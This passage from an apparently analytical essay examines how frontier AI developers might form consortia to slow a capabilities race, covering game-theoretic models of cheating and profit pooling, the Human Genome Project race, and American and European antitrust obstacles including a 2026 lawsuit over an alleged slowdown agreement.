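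Milder promises do about as badly in relative terms. A developer that limits itself to 10 percent lowers the risk to 68 percent, and the same limit on everyone lowers it to 52 percent. Whether rivals slow down in response to a small step depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals speed up if the prize is less than three times the value of each one's ordinary business. In Gan's baseline, it is exactly three times that value.

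The developer that slows down gives up a lot for this partial improvement, while its rivals enjoy the lower risk and better odds of winning the prize. C has the same advantage as an outsider. A consortium could compensate the developer that slows down, but the money would have to come from the rivals still racing, and they get most of the benefit whether they pay or not.

### The race to read the genome

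The Human Genome Project shows how much a single outsider can change a consortium. Formed in 1990, this international group of publicly funded laboratories set out to read the full sequence of human DNA and release it freely. According to Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*, it had the task largely to itself until 1998. Then the geneticist Craig Venter announced that his new company, Celera, would finish sooner and for less money.

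The consortium moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rougher working draft by 2001, although its scientists had previously refused to release anything below a high standard. An official at the US National Institutes of Health admitted to Time that this would not have happened without Celera's announcement (*Racing To Map Our DNA*). In early 1999 the consortium moved the draft forward again, to spring 2000. Its leaders attributed the second change to efficient sequencing in the pilot phase, though some researchers credited the race, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule*.

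John Sulston's memoir, *The Common Thread* (2002), supports the researchers' view, though he ran the Sanger Centre, the project's main British laboratory, and was not a neutral observer. He describes a meeting in February 1999 at which the five largest centres debated the new deadline for most of a day. Bob Waterston, who ran the St. Louis centre, feared abandoning a method that had already produced about 15 percent of the sequence in finished form. Sulston argued for the faster draft partly because publishing it would prevent anyone from patenting the sequence itself. His laboratory then had to triple its output in less than a year.

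Not everyone in the group of five cared about beating Celera, but as long as some did, Sulston writes, the others had to match their pace or lose parts of the genome to faster centres. Competition from an outsider had led the members to race one another. The smaller centres suffered most, because the leaders concentrated money in a few large laboratories. French, German and Japanese groups could keep their claims to particular stretches of DNA only if they met the new deadline. André Rosenthal, who led the German effort, complained that the policy had not been agreed in the earlier international spirit.

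Celera also nearly drew away part of the consortium. The US Department of Energy's laboratories belonged to the public project, but the department negotiated with Venter to let Celera do some of the department's share of the work at no cost to the government. The project's leaders blocked the deal, officially because the department had not consulted the other members and because it might have delayed publication.

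Perkin-Elmer was the company most certain to gain, because it had launched Celera and also made the sequencing machines. It would own a valuable business if Celera won, and the public project would have to buy its new machines at $300,000 each to keep up. Tony White, its chief executive, later said of the announcement, "we set off an arms race". Perkin-Elmer's sequencing business reported sales of more than $1 billion in the following year. Companies that sell computing power to frontier developers may also profit from a race that their customers would like to end.

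The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, after what Science News called an uneasy truce. Faster sequencing was good for medicine, and its worst effect on the public was a rougher first version. A frontier AI consortium under the same pressure might also cut quality first, which could mean its members run fewer safety tests.

### Dues, staff and audits

The genome centres shared the work. Dues are the simplest way to share it, because money is easy to count. SEMATECH's dues rose with chip sales and the SNP Consortium's were fixed, so neither charged members more for moving faster. A consortium of frontier developers could base dues on the computing power each uses for capability research, as in the levy example, but it would have to measure that use.

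Members would have to contribute staff as well as money, because the people who best understand a frontier model usually work for the company that built it. A member can easily send people it doesn't mind losing, and SEMATECH's members disagreed about whether this had happened there. The consortium can make this less likely by choosing the staff itself, or by letting them take what they learn back to their employers, so that a member that sends its best people benefits most.

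Holmstrom's result depends on nobody being able to tell who did what, so audits are valuable only if they reveal something about a member's own effort. The five largest genome centres held a conference call every Friday in which each reported its output for the past week and predicted the weeks ahead. Sulston thought these reports were crucial to keeping the project on schedule. The centres also added new sequence to a public database every day, so anybody, including Celera, could check what they had done.

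Measuring output can also push members toward whatever work is measured. The centre led by Eric Lander at the Whitehead Institute planned to spend almost all its money on raw sequencing, and was on course to become the largest by that measure. The Sanger Centre and St. Louis also kept mapping the genome and finishing the sequence, and St. Louis supplied mapped DNA to Lander and everyone else. An auditor who looked only at raw sequence would have rated the centres doing this shared work as less productive. Safety research is harder to measure than DNA sequencing. Auditors could check how much computing power and staff time each developer gives to it, but they would need experts to judge its quality.

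## What keeps a member from racing in secret or walking out?

Audits can show whether members do their share of the joint work, but a member could do its share and still run its own faster project. The consortium may not be able to enforce the agreement in court. If the members come from different countries, no single court has power over all of them, and a judge might refuse to enforce an agreement between rivals to go slowly. Members would then keep to the agreement only as long as doing so benefited them more than breaking it.

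### How soon the others must find out

Say that a member earns c a month while everyone cooperates. If it races in secret, it earns d a month until the others find out after L months. They then go back to racing, and the cheater earns p a month from then on. A payment that arrives a month later is worth δ times as much as the same payment today, where δ is slightly below 1. Cooperating forever is worth c / (1 − δ), and cheating is worth

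(d × (1 − δ^L) + p × δ^L) / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when

δ^L ≥ (d − c) / (d − p).

With c at 30, d at 60 and p at 10, the right-hand side is 0.6. If δ is 0.95, δ^L is 0.63 after nine months and just under 0.6 after ten, so the others must notice cheating within about nine months. A member that cooperates gets 600 in total, while one that cheats gets 570 if the others take nine months to notice and 601 if they take ten.

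The limit on how long cheating can go unnoticed before it becomes worthwhile depends heavily on δ, the monthly discount factor. Gan's developers discount the future by only 0.25 percent a month, and at that rate the others could take 17 years to notice. A δ of 0.95 makes sense if there is also about a 1 in 21 chance each month that the race will end. Cheating becomes more tempting as the finish gets closer, because the race may end before the cheater is punished.

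The limit also depends on how bad the renewed race would be. If the payoff from that race were 20 a month instead of 10, the others would have to notice within five months. Better safety research could therefore make secret racing harder to deter by making an open race less frightening.

Inspections can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. With the original numbers, an 8 percent chance each month of catching a cheat would be enough. Inspectors would need more than a year on average to catch one, but the cheat has to consider the risk of being caught early.

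All this assumes that a return to racing would punish the cheater, which may not be true if it keeps its lead. In Gan's contest, a nine-month lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from one third to about one half, and the rivals can't undo that by racing again. If each month of secret work adds 3 a month to what the cheater earns in the race that follows, the others must notice within four months to deter it. After seven months the cheater would earn 31 a month in an open race, more than it earned by cooperating, so the threat no longer deters it. If it can finish the technology before anyone notices, a later race can't punish it.

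*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on who wins. A consortium would also have the least time to catch a member cheating in those races.

### Two developers and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) drops the fixed monthly payments. Two developers can change speed at any moment, from a stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in preparing institutions, rises at a fixed rate below that maximum. There is no danger while both developers are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the leader gets further above the threshold.

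Each developer's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. For example, a year at full speed might raise a developer's profit by 20 percent and lower its rival's by 10 percent, while the threshold rises at half of full speed. If both race, each one's profit grows by 10 percent a year. If both keep level with the threshold, which is called pacing in the model, it grows by 5 percent. Slowing down together therefore lowers each developer's profit growth by 5 percentage points a year, and is worth it only if racing carries an annual risk of disaster above 5 percent.

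The developer loses more if it slows down alone, because it gives up half of its own 20 percent growth, or 10 points, while its rival's progress keeps lowering its profit. These two losses mark the boundaries between three regions. In the table, α is the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g is the threshold speed as a fraction of full speed.

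| Danger of racing | In the example | What the developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Under 5% a year | Race; they can't sustain pacing |
| Between the two boundaries | 5% to 10% a year | Either race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Over 10% a year | Pace; constant racing is no longer stable |

In the middle region, both developers do better if both pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race. In one of the model's examples, a developer that slows down for a while against a rival that never does ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had kept racing. That small loss is enough to keep both racing. A consortium could help without changing anyone's payoffs, by giving each developer good reason to believe the other will slow down.

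Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries, which would fall to 2.5 and 5 percent if the threshold rose at three quarters of full speed. More patient developers are also easier to restrain when the danger grows with distance from the threshold, because they care more about the later, riskier part of the race. But if the risk rises steadily with that distance, racing remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the developers can.

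An agreement can also come too late. If the developers are already too far above the threshold, they keep racing rather than pause until it catches up, because they would give up too much growth and face danger for too long while waiting.

### When the newest models are hidden

A developer may use a new AI system internally for months before selling it. In another version of the model, capability stays hidden for a fixed time and affects profits and danger only once the developer deploys it. A cheater can race throughout that period, so it already has a lead when its rival sees the first unexpectedly strong system. If both then race at full speed, the rival never closes the gap.

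In the model's example, with a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the longest delay at which pacing still holds is about one year if racing carries a 5.5 percent annual risk, two years at 6 percent and eight years at 8 percent. Above 10 percent, pacing holds whatever the delay, and below 5 percent it never holds. These limits are long because profits change slowly in the example. If profits, danger and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the two-year limit would be about 11 weeks.

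Faster detection can also make restraint harder. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a developer can't restart once it has stopped, and that each developer suspects its rival may be the kind that never stops. The two could agree to stop on the same day, but if each can quickly detect whether the other has stopped, a developer can wait past that day and stop only once it knows its rival has.

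In one example, racing leads to a disaster after a year on average, and each of the two developers thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, both can stop on an agreed date, though they may also race forever. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race until the disaster. If it takes less than seven months, it is worthwhile for one to stop first and let the other follow. Somewhat better monitoring could therefore be worse than poor monitoring, unless inspectors can confirm that everyone has stopped at the same time.

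### What sharing profits would change

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* doesn't include profit pooling, but one can extend it to do so. If one member races in secret for a year while its partner keeps pace with the threshold, the racer ends up half a year's progress ahead of where it should be. This raises its own profit by about 10 percent and lowers its partner's by about 5 percent. If the two pool half of their profits and split the pool equally, each receives three quarters of its own profit and a quarter of the other's.

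| Share of profits pooled | Change in cheater's income | Change in partner's income |
|---|---|---|
| None | +10% | −5% |
| Half | +6.25% | −1.25% |
| All | +2.5% | +2.5% |

The danger is the same in every row, so the cheater takes the same risk for less money. With half of the profits pooled, a developer would slow down on its own once the annual risk passed about 6.25 percent instead of 10 percent. With two thirds pooled, it would do so at 5 percent, the level at which slowing down together starts to pay, and the middle region would disappear. Pooling wouldn't move the lower boundary, because it doesn't change what the two developers earn together. Above two thirds, each would start to hold back even when progress was worth the risk, hoping to live off the other's work. (These figures hold for small leads. Profits compound in the model, so a developer that expected to get very far ahead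 would gain more from cheating.)

A hidden model earns nothing until its developer deploys it, and by then the other members know about it. If they respond by dissolving the pool, the cheater keeps the whole 10 percent and sharing doesn't deter cheating. The duty to share therefore has to outlast the consortium. For instance, members could own shares in one another that a cheater can't cancel.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

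A leader may prefer to give a laggard technology instead of money. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states racing toward a breakthrough that would give the winner a lasting advantage. Smaller discoveries along the way are useful in themselves, but research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. The two can strike a bargain in which the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The laggard progresses steadily without doing research, the leader no longer has to fear losing, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

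When the small discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up anyway. When they are valuable and much depends on the breakthrough, the bargain may hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard that is one behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, and if it is three or more behind, the leader isn't worried enough to keep sharing.

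In that example, a state that loses the race is worse off by 4 in every later period. If it is worse off by only 1, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader has less to fear from a race. High stakes make the leader willing to accept the deal here, although Askell and colleagues expected them to hinder cooperation.

Cash payments often work less well than sharing knowledge. If the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race, the laggard falls further behind each year, until it could no longer win and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and starts racing before that point. The leader can foresee that too and stops paying even earlier, so the deal may never start. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to resume racing. Profit pools have the same weakness as cash payments if they depend on the leader continuing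 to pay.

The model for this bargain is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and the treaty guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. Several states close to being able to build a bomb had objected to a draft that offered them little in return. The treaty probably wasn't the only reason most of them held back, since nuclear-armed allies also protected some of them.

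The bargain leaves the whole prize with the leader, so it fails the gap test, but it can still remove a competitor. It suits an outsider that is some way behind. Frontier developers that are nearly level would more often resemble the laggard that is one discovery behind and prefers to race. The leader also needs something useful to give away that doesn't bring the laggard much closer to the breakthrough, which may be hard to find with general-purpose AI.

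### Partners who learn and leave

A member can also leave openly. The others then respond at once, so in the monthly example the member would earn 10 instead of 30 and have no reason to leave. But if it has learned enough from its partners to earn 35 in an open race, it will leave.

Hamel (1991), in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances*, examined nine business alliances in detail and found that some partners were better than others at learning, which shifted the bargaining power between them. Hamel also warned that a long life may be a poor measure of an alliance's success, since a partner that has learned what it wanted may be happy to see it end. A consortium meant to slow a race can't accept departures so easily, because a member that leaves with everyone's methods is a more dangerous competitor than it was when it joined.

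Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, distinguish common benefits, which all partners receive, from private benefits, which a partner gets for itself. They argue that partners compete hardest inside an alliance when private benefits are large compared with common ones, and that a company's opportunities outside the alliance strongly affect how it behaves inside. A frontier developer could use a better training method in everything it sells, so its private benefits from joint research would be large. A share of pooled profits is a common benefit that a member could lose by leaving, so it gives members a reason to stay. SEMATECH offered no such share, and three of its members left when they no longer liked its research.

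Similar partners may be easier to keep together. *Learning from competing partners* finds that rivals were more likely to reorganise or take over their alliances when they contributed different skills than when they contributed similar ones, although both kinds of alliance were equally likely to shut down. *Asymmetric performance*, which covers 135 alliances between rival car makers from 1966 to 1995, finds that combining different skills also led to larger changes in the partners' relative market shares. Frontier developers have broadly similar skills, which is mildly encouraging.

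Learning doesn't always turn into a race, either. In a model by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2021), partners sometimes make their own work easier to understand so that the other can learn from it. But these studies cover alliances in general, which companies usually form to get ahead, so they provide little evidence about how long members would stay in one that held them back.

### What the members would have to see

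A secret race needs computing power, staff and somewhere to test the resulting models. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would probably be visible because it requires hiring people and buying resources. A little cheating might even help secure an agreement, since it makes laggards more willing to sign and doesn't frighten the leader much.

This argument works better for new computing power than for computing power a developer already has. A new data centre needs land, electricity and a great many chips, and it's hard to hide all of them. But a developer can move existing chips from serving customers to research inside the same building. In Gan's model, a developer that broke the common rule and raced would move about half of its computing power into capability research, and an inspector who only counted chips would see no difference. Inspectors would need records of what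 the chips were doing and a way to check that the records were complete.

Rivals likewise notice when a developer hires a hundred researchers, but not when it moves a hundred of its own from safety to capabilities. However, researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and many of them want a slower pace. A developer that raced in secret for nine months would have to trust everyone involved to keep quiet, including any of the 1,386 employees who signed the 2026 open letter.

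Internal models matter most for monitoring, because a lead shows up there first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an evaluator such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) working inside the company. This would shorten the period in which a cheater can build a lead. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers were using internally in February and March. That was a useful start, but a consortium would need a continuous record of how fast each member was advancing, including in projects the member would rather not show.

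The evaluator would also have to be careful about what it told members. It might report only whether each was keeping to the limit, to avoid the danger that Armstrong and colleagues saw in rivals knowing one another's exact capability. Stafford and Trager are less worried about this. They point out that developers don't yet know what it will take to reach the breakthrough, so they can't work out from a rival's position how little care they can get away with.

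In 2026, most checks on secret racing still depended on what developers chose to show. The employees' open letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI, which suggests people inside the companies didn't think those tools were ready.

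## Would competition law allow frontier developers to share gains and slow down?

Under American and European competition law, a court could refuse to enforce a consortium's agreement, and the members could also have to pay fines or damages for making it.

### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, outlaws contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

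Judges treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal *per se*, or in themselves. If three bakeries agree on the price of bread, or to bake less of it, they lose however good their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. If the three bakeries buy an oven together, a plaintiff must first show that this harms competition in the bread market. The bakeries can answer that it makes bread cheaper, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have made bread just as cheap. Plaintiffs win few cases under the rule of reason, so the court's choice of method matters a great deal.

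Customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their loss, and they can collect the full amount from any one company in the agreement. Suppose 10 million people pay for AI subscriptions, and a jury finds that an agreement to slow down reduced the value of each subscription by $1 a month for a year. The loss is $120 million, so the award is $360 million.

Section 1 covers only agreements, so a developer can lawfully slow down on its own. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) uses a promise in OpenAI's charter to show how easily a company can go from acting alone to making an agreement. The charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide to stop on its own. But it would presumably need the other project's consent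 to assist it, and once the two settled terms, they would have an agreement between competitors under which one of them stops producing.

### Why safety is a weak defence

Developers accused of slowing down together would likely say they did it to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that engineers who underbid one another would cut corners and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition benefits the public, so defendants could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition in their industry was harmful.

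The society lost without any court deciding whether cheap engineering was dangerous, because the answer would not have changed the outcome. Frontier developers could face the same obstacle. Even if Gan's estimate of how much danger a common rule would remove is right, a judge who followed the 1978 ruling could refuse to consider it.

Defendants may still argue that an agreement improves competition. A common safety test, for example, could help customers compare products. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Court declined to apply the per se rule to limits on televised college football because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things, but it still struck down the limits. Frontier developers would struggle to use this exception, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

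Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient toward frontier AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But he doubts this would reassure a company's lawyers, who must also weigh the cost of years of litigation. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

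### What the joint-research acts protect

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because it feared that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. In 1993 it extended the law to joint production. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research covered by the act, which defines such research broadly to include theoretical work, experiments, testing prototypes and exchanging research results.

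Members can get further protection by registering with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law. Within 90 days of signing, they must tell the agencies who they are and what the venture is for. If they later lose a lawsuit over the disclosed activities, they owe only the actual loss, which would be $120 million instead of $360 million in the subscription example. Registration does not make an agreement lawful, and anyone can still sue.

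The act doesn't protect most of what a consortium would need to slow a race. It excludes agreements that restrict output or divide up markets, and exchanges of information about prices and sales that the joint research doesn't require. It also excludes limits on members' separate research, unless they are needed to stop members from misusing shared secrets. SEMATECH left its members' private research alone, but a consortium that wanted its members to stop racing would need to limit it.

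### Four agreements under American law

Frontier developers could defend joint safety testing more easily than other forms of cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's publicly released models, and Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased ones partly for fear of regulators. By testing an unreleased model, a rival would learn how strong the next product will be and perhaps when it will arrive, which would help the two avoid competing. An independent evaluator that passed on only the safety findings would reduce this risk. The developers would face more legal risk if they also agreed to withhold any model that failed.

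The joint-research act also covers shared research, provided that members remain free to do their own research. But a venture that included every leading developer would have no outside competitors, and a court applying the rule of reason would take that into account.

A profit pool is riskier. In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, kept separate newsrooms but set prices together and split their combined profits in a fixed ratio. The Supreme Court ruled against them, and objected to the pool partly because it reduced each paper's incentive to compete for readers and advertisers. A pool does this by narrowing the gap between what the winner and the loser earn.

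In *California v. Safeway* (2011), the federal appeals court for the western states was more lenient toward companies that shared revenue. Supermarket chains in Southern California had agreed that any chain that gained business from the others during a strike would hand over 15 percent of the extra revenue. The court refused to condemn the agreement without a fuller inquiry, partly because it was temporary and other supermarkets were still competing. A pool meant to slow frontier AI, however, would have to last for years and include nearly every developer that could win the race.

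Companies may share the profits of something they really make together, as Pfizer and BioNTech did with their vaccine. Frontier developers could therefore reduce the legal risk by forming one company to build a joint model. But if that model replaced their separate models, competition authorities could treat this as a merger and try to block it.

A limit on speed is the hardest to defend, because it closely resembles an agreement to produce less. Felstead analyses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. There is little legal risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but a court might find a formal agreement between them illegal per se. Felstead thinks the developers would be better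 placed if each signed a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

The smog case might have settled whether slower development counts as lower output, but it ended in a consent decree.

### Why the useful features are the risky ones

Suppose A, B and C pool a third of the prize of 90. In the simple contest, their total spending on speed falls from 60 to 40. For people worried about the danger, that reduction is the purpose of the pool, but in court the plaintiffs' economist could present the missing 20 as innovation that customers have lost. Pooling more would slow the race further and also strengthen the case against the members.

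Including every rival causes the same problem. Until December 2024, American guidelines on cooperation between competitors offered a "safety zone" to joint research if at least three independent developers outside the venture could do similar work. Suppose six equal developers compete for the prize of 90 and each spends 12.5 on speed. If three of them form a consortium and act as a single contestant, the other three each raise their spending to about 16.9. Total spending falls from 75 to 67.5, but the fastest developers move faster than before. This consortium would have met the old guidelines' condition because it leaves three rivals outside, and it fails the coverage test for the same reason.

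Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work would also prove that its members had an agreement. To catch a member that is secretly racing, the others need a written limit, inspection records and a penalty for cheating, and plaintiffs could request all of these as evidence. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but the members would have less reason to trust it.

### The European rules

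The diesel fines were based on Article 101 of the EU's main treaty, which bans agreements that restrict competition. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide sales.

The European Commission automatically exempts many joint research agreements under a regulation it renewed in 2023. If the members already compete, their combined share of the relevant markets must not exceed 25 percent. The exemption lasts as long as the joint research does, and if the members also sell the results together, it continues for seven years after the first sale. Every member must have full access to the results. Members lose the exemption if they restrict one another's research in unrelated fields or after the project ends, or if they agree to limit their sales, with some exceptions for jointly made products.

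European law is more lenient than the American act in letting members of a joint research project agree not to do competing research in the same field while the project is running. A small group of trailing developers could use this exemption to build one joint model and share what it earned, but a consortium of the leading developers would probably exceed the 25 percent limit.

Above the limit, companies must judge for themselves whether their agreement meets four conditions. It must improve production or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in the market. Felstead quotes EU guidance that joint research is most likely to bring progress when partners contribute complementary skills. Frontier developers instead have similar skills, as did the members of the most successful Japanese consortia.

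Safety may count for more in Europe than in the United States. For agreements with environmental or social goals, the European Commission's 2023 guidelines let companies count benefits to society at large if the affected customers are among those who gain. Paying chatbot users would meet that condition, since they too would gain from avoiding a catastrophe. The guidelines also allow such an agreement to cover a whole industry if the companies still compete strongly in some important way. Developers that slowed down together might satisfy this if they still competed on price, but pooling all their profits would make it much harder. Developers would also have to show that the danger was real and that a milder agreement would not have been enough, which is difficult when expert estimates differ so widely.

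### Amodei's request and the Buist lawsuit

The American dispute became concrete in September 2026. Amodei divided his proposal into steps that happen to follow the legal distinction between acting alone and agreeing with competitors. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators continuing access to its work. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the companies' discussions "or at least" enabled them, and asked it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

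Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, making subscriptions worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages and an order against the agreement.

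Cartel cases usually depend on secret emails or a member who confesses, as Daimler did, but the Buist plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

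The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under the 1978 engineers' ruling they don't need to, because sincere concern is not a defence. They also don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that letting private deals between profit-seeking companies control AI safety is itself dangerous.

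The companies did not immediately comment on the lawsuit, and news outlets had reported no formal reply or ruling by early December 2026. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Lehane had given a partial answer three days before the plaintiffs filed. He expected to need no waiver because airlines may already share sensitive information for safety.

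The plaintiffs face two difficulties. First, a Section 1 complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, but four executives can each say in public that the industry should slow down without having agreed to anything. Second, even if there was an agreement, the plaintiffs must show that it harmed them, which means estimating how good the models would otherwise have been. The case shows that a slowdown can easily lead to a lawsuit, but it is not yet clear whether such a lawsuit can succeed.

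### Exemption, guidance or neither

Felstead wants Congress to protect some agreements explicitly, but he does not want a general exemption for AI companies. One proposal would amend the joint-research act to allow limits on output that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The limits would be temporary, public and open to review. He also suggests copying a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. That would help developers exchange safety findings, but it would not allow them to slow down together. His main argument, also made in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), is that fear of a lawsuit can prevent cooperation that would turn out to be lawful.

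Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give AI developers antitrust exemptions for safety cooperation. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought that weighing safety against lost competition might contradict the engineers' ruling and would invite companies to raise other social goals too. This respondent preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than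 Congress can change a law.

That flexibility is a disadvantage for a consortium that has to last for years. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their old guidelines, including the safety zone, in a single vote. By June 2026 they were asking for public comments on new ones, and several people had urged them to protect safety cooperation.

The Justice Department can also review a specific plan in advance and say whether it would object. But neither this review nor general guidance stops customers or states from suing, so a waiver of this kind would not have prevented the Buist lawsuit. Approval from officials is no defence either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies had no immunity for propping up prices, even if officials had tacitly approved.

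The Defense Production Act may already give the president a stronger tool. It lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision when national defence requires it, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more goods to hospitals, but it is unclear whether the law would cover an agreement to hold a product back.

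Other critics think the companies deserve no special treatment. Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the arrangement "a cartel by another name" and accused the leading companies of wanting to set the rules for everyone else. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable, because a safety standard that costs $50 million a year to meet would be a minor expense for a company with $50 billion in sales but could ruin one with $100 million.

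Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, made a similar argument on 15 September. He said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because regulation could keep out new competitors. But in 2024 he opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, would not say whether the companies should get an exemption until he had consulted the rest of the administration.

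Congress could avoid most of the antitrust problem by limiting the pace of development by law. As Felstead notes, companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. Such a law would serve as Gan's common rule, at least for developers under American jurisdiction, without requiring rivals to make agreements with each other. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the incentive to keep AI safe.

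A speed limit would not make a profit pool legal, but Congress could. In 1970, a year after the Tucson ruling, it allowed newspapers to pool profits if one of them was in danger of failing and their newsrooms stayed separate. A law for frontier developers could permit a pool on condition that members kept competing on price and remained free to publish safety findings. But the 1970 law was meant to rescue newspapers that might have closed. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has said there is "no world" in which he would grant an exemption to "the most powerful companies in the history of the world".

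## Which arrangements for frontier AI would actually share the prize?

Most arrangements that frontier developers have adopted leave the prize with the winner. The arrangements that would divide it have not been put into practice.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help a safety-conscious rival that got close to AGI before it did. It said it was worried that the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

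OpenAI did not ask for a share of the winnings in return for its promise to help a rival, so the gap between winning and losing stays as wide as before. Keeping the promise would require a large sacrifice when it applied. The promise could even increase the reward for speed. If C promises to help whichever of A and B first gets close, that developer loses a rival and gains C's staff and chips, so A and B have more reason to hurry until then. They also have a reason to be careful, since C would only help a project it considered safe.

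If C kept its promise, the number of competitors would fall, which makes the race safer in Gan's model. But C's help would also speed up the developer that received it. If C doubled the computing power behind that developer's research, its progress would be about 40 percent faster by Gan's formula. The charter does not require the project to spend the extra resources on safety.

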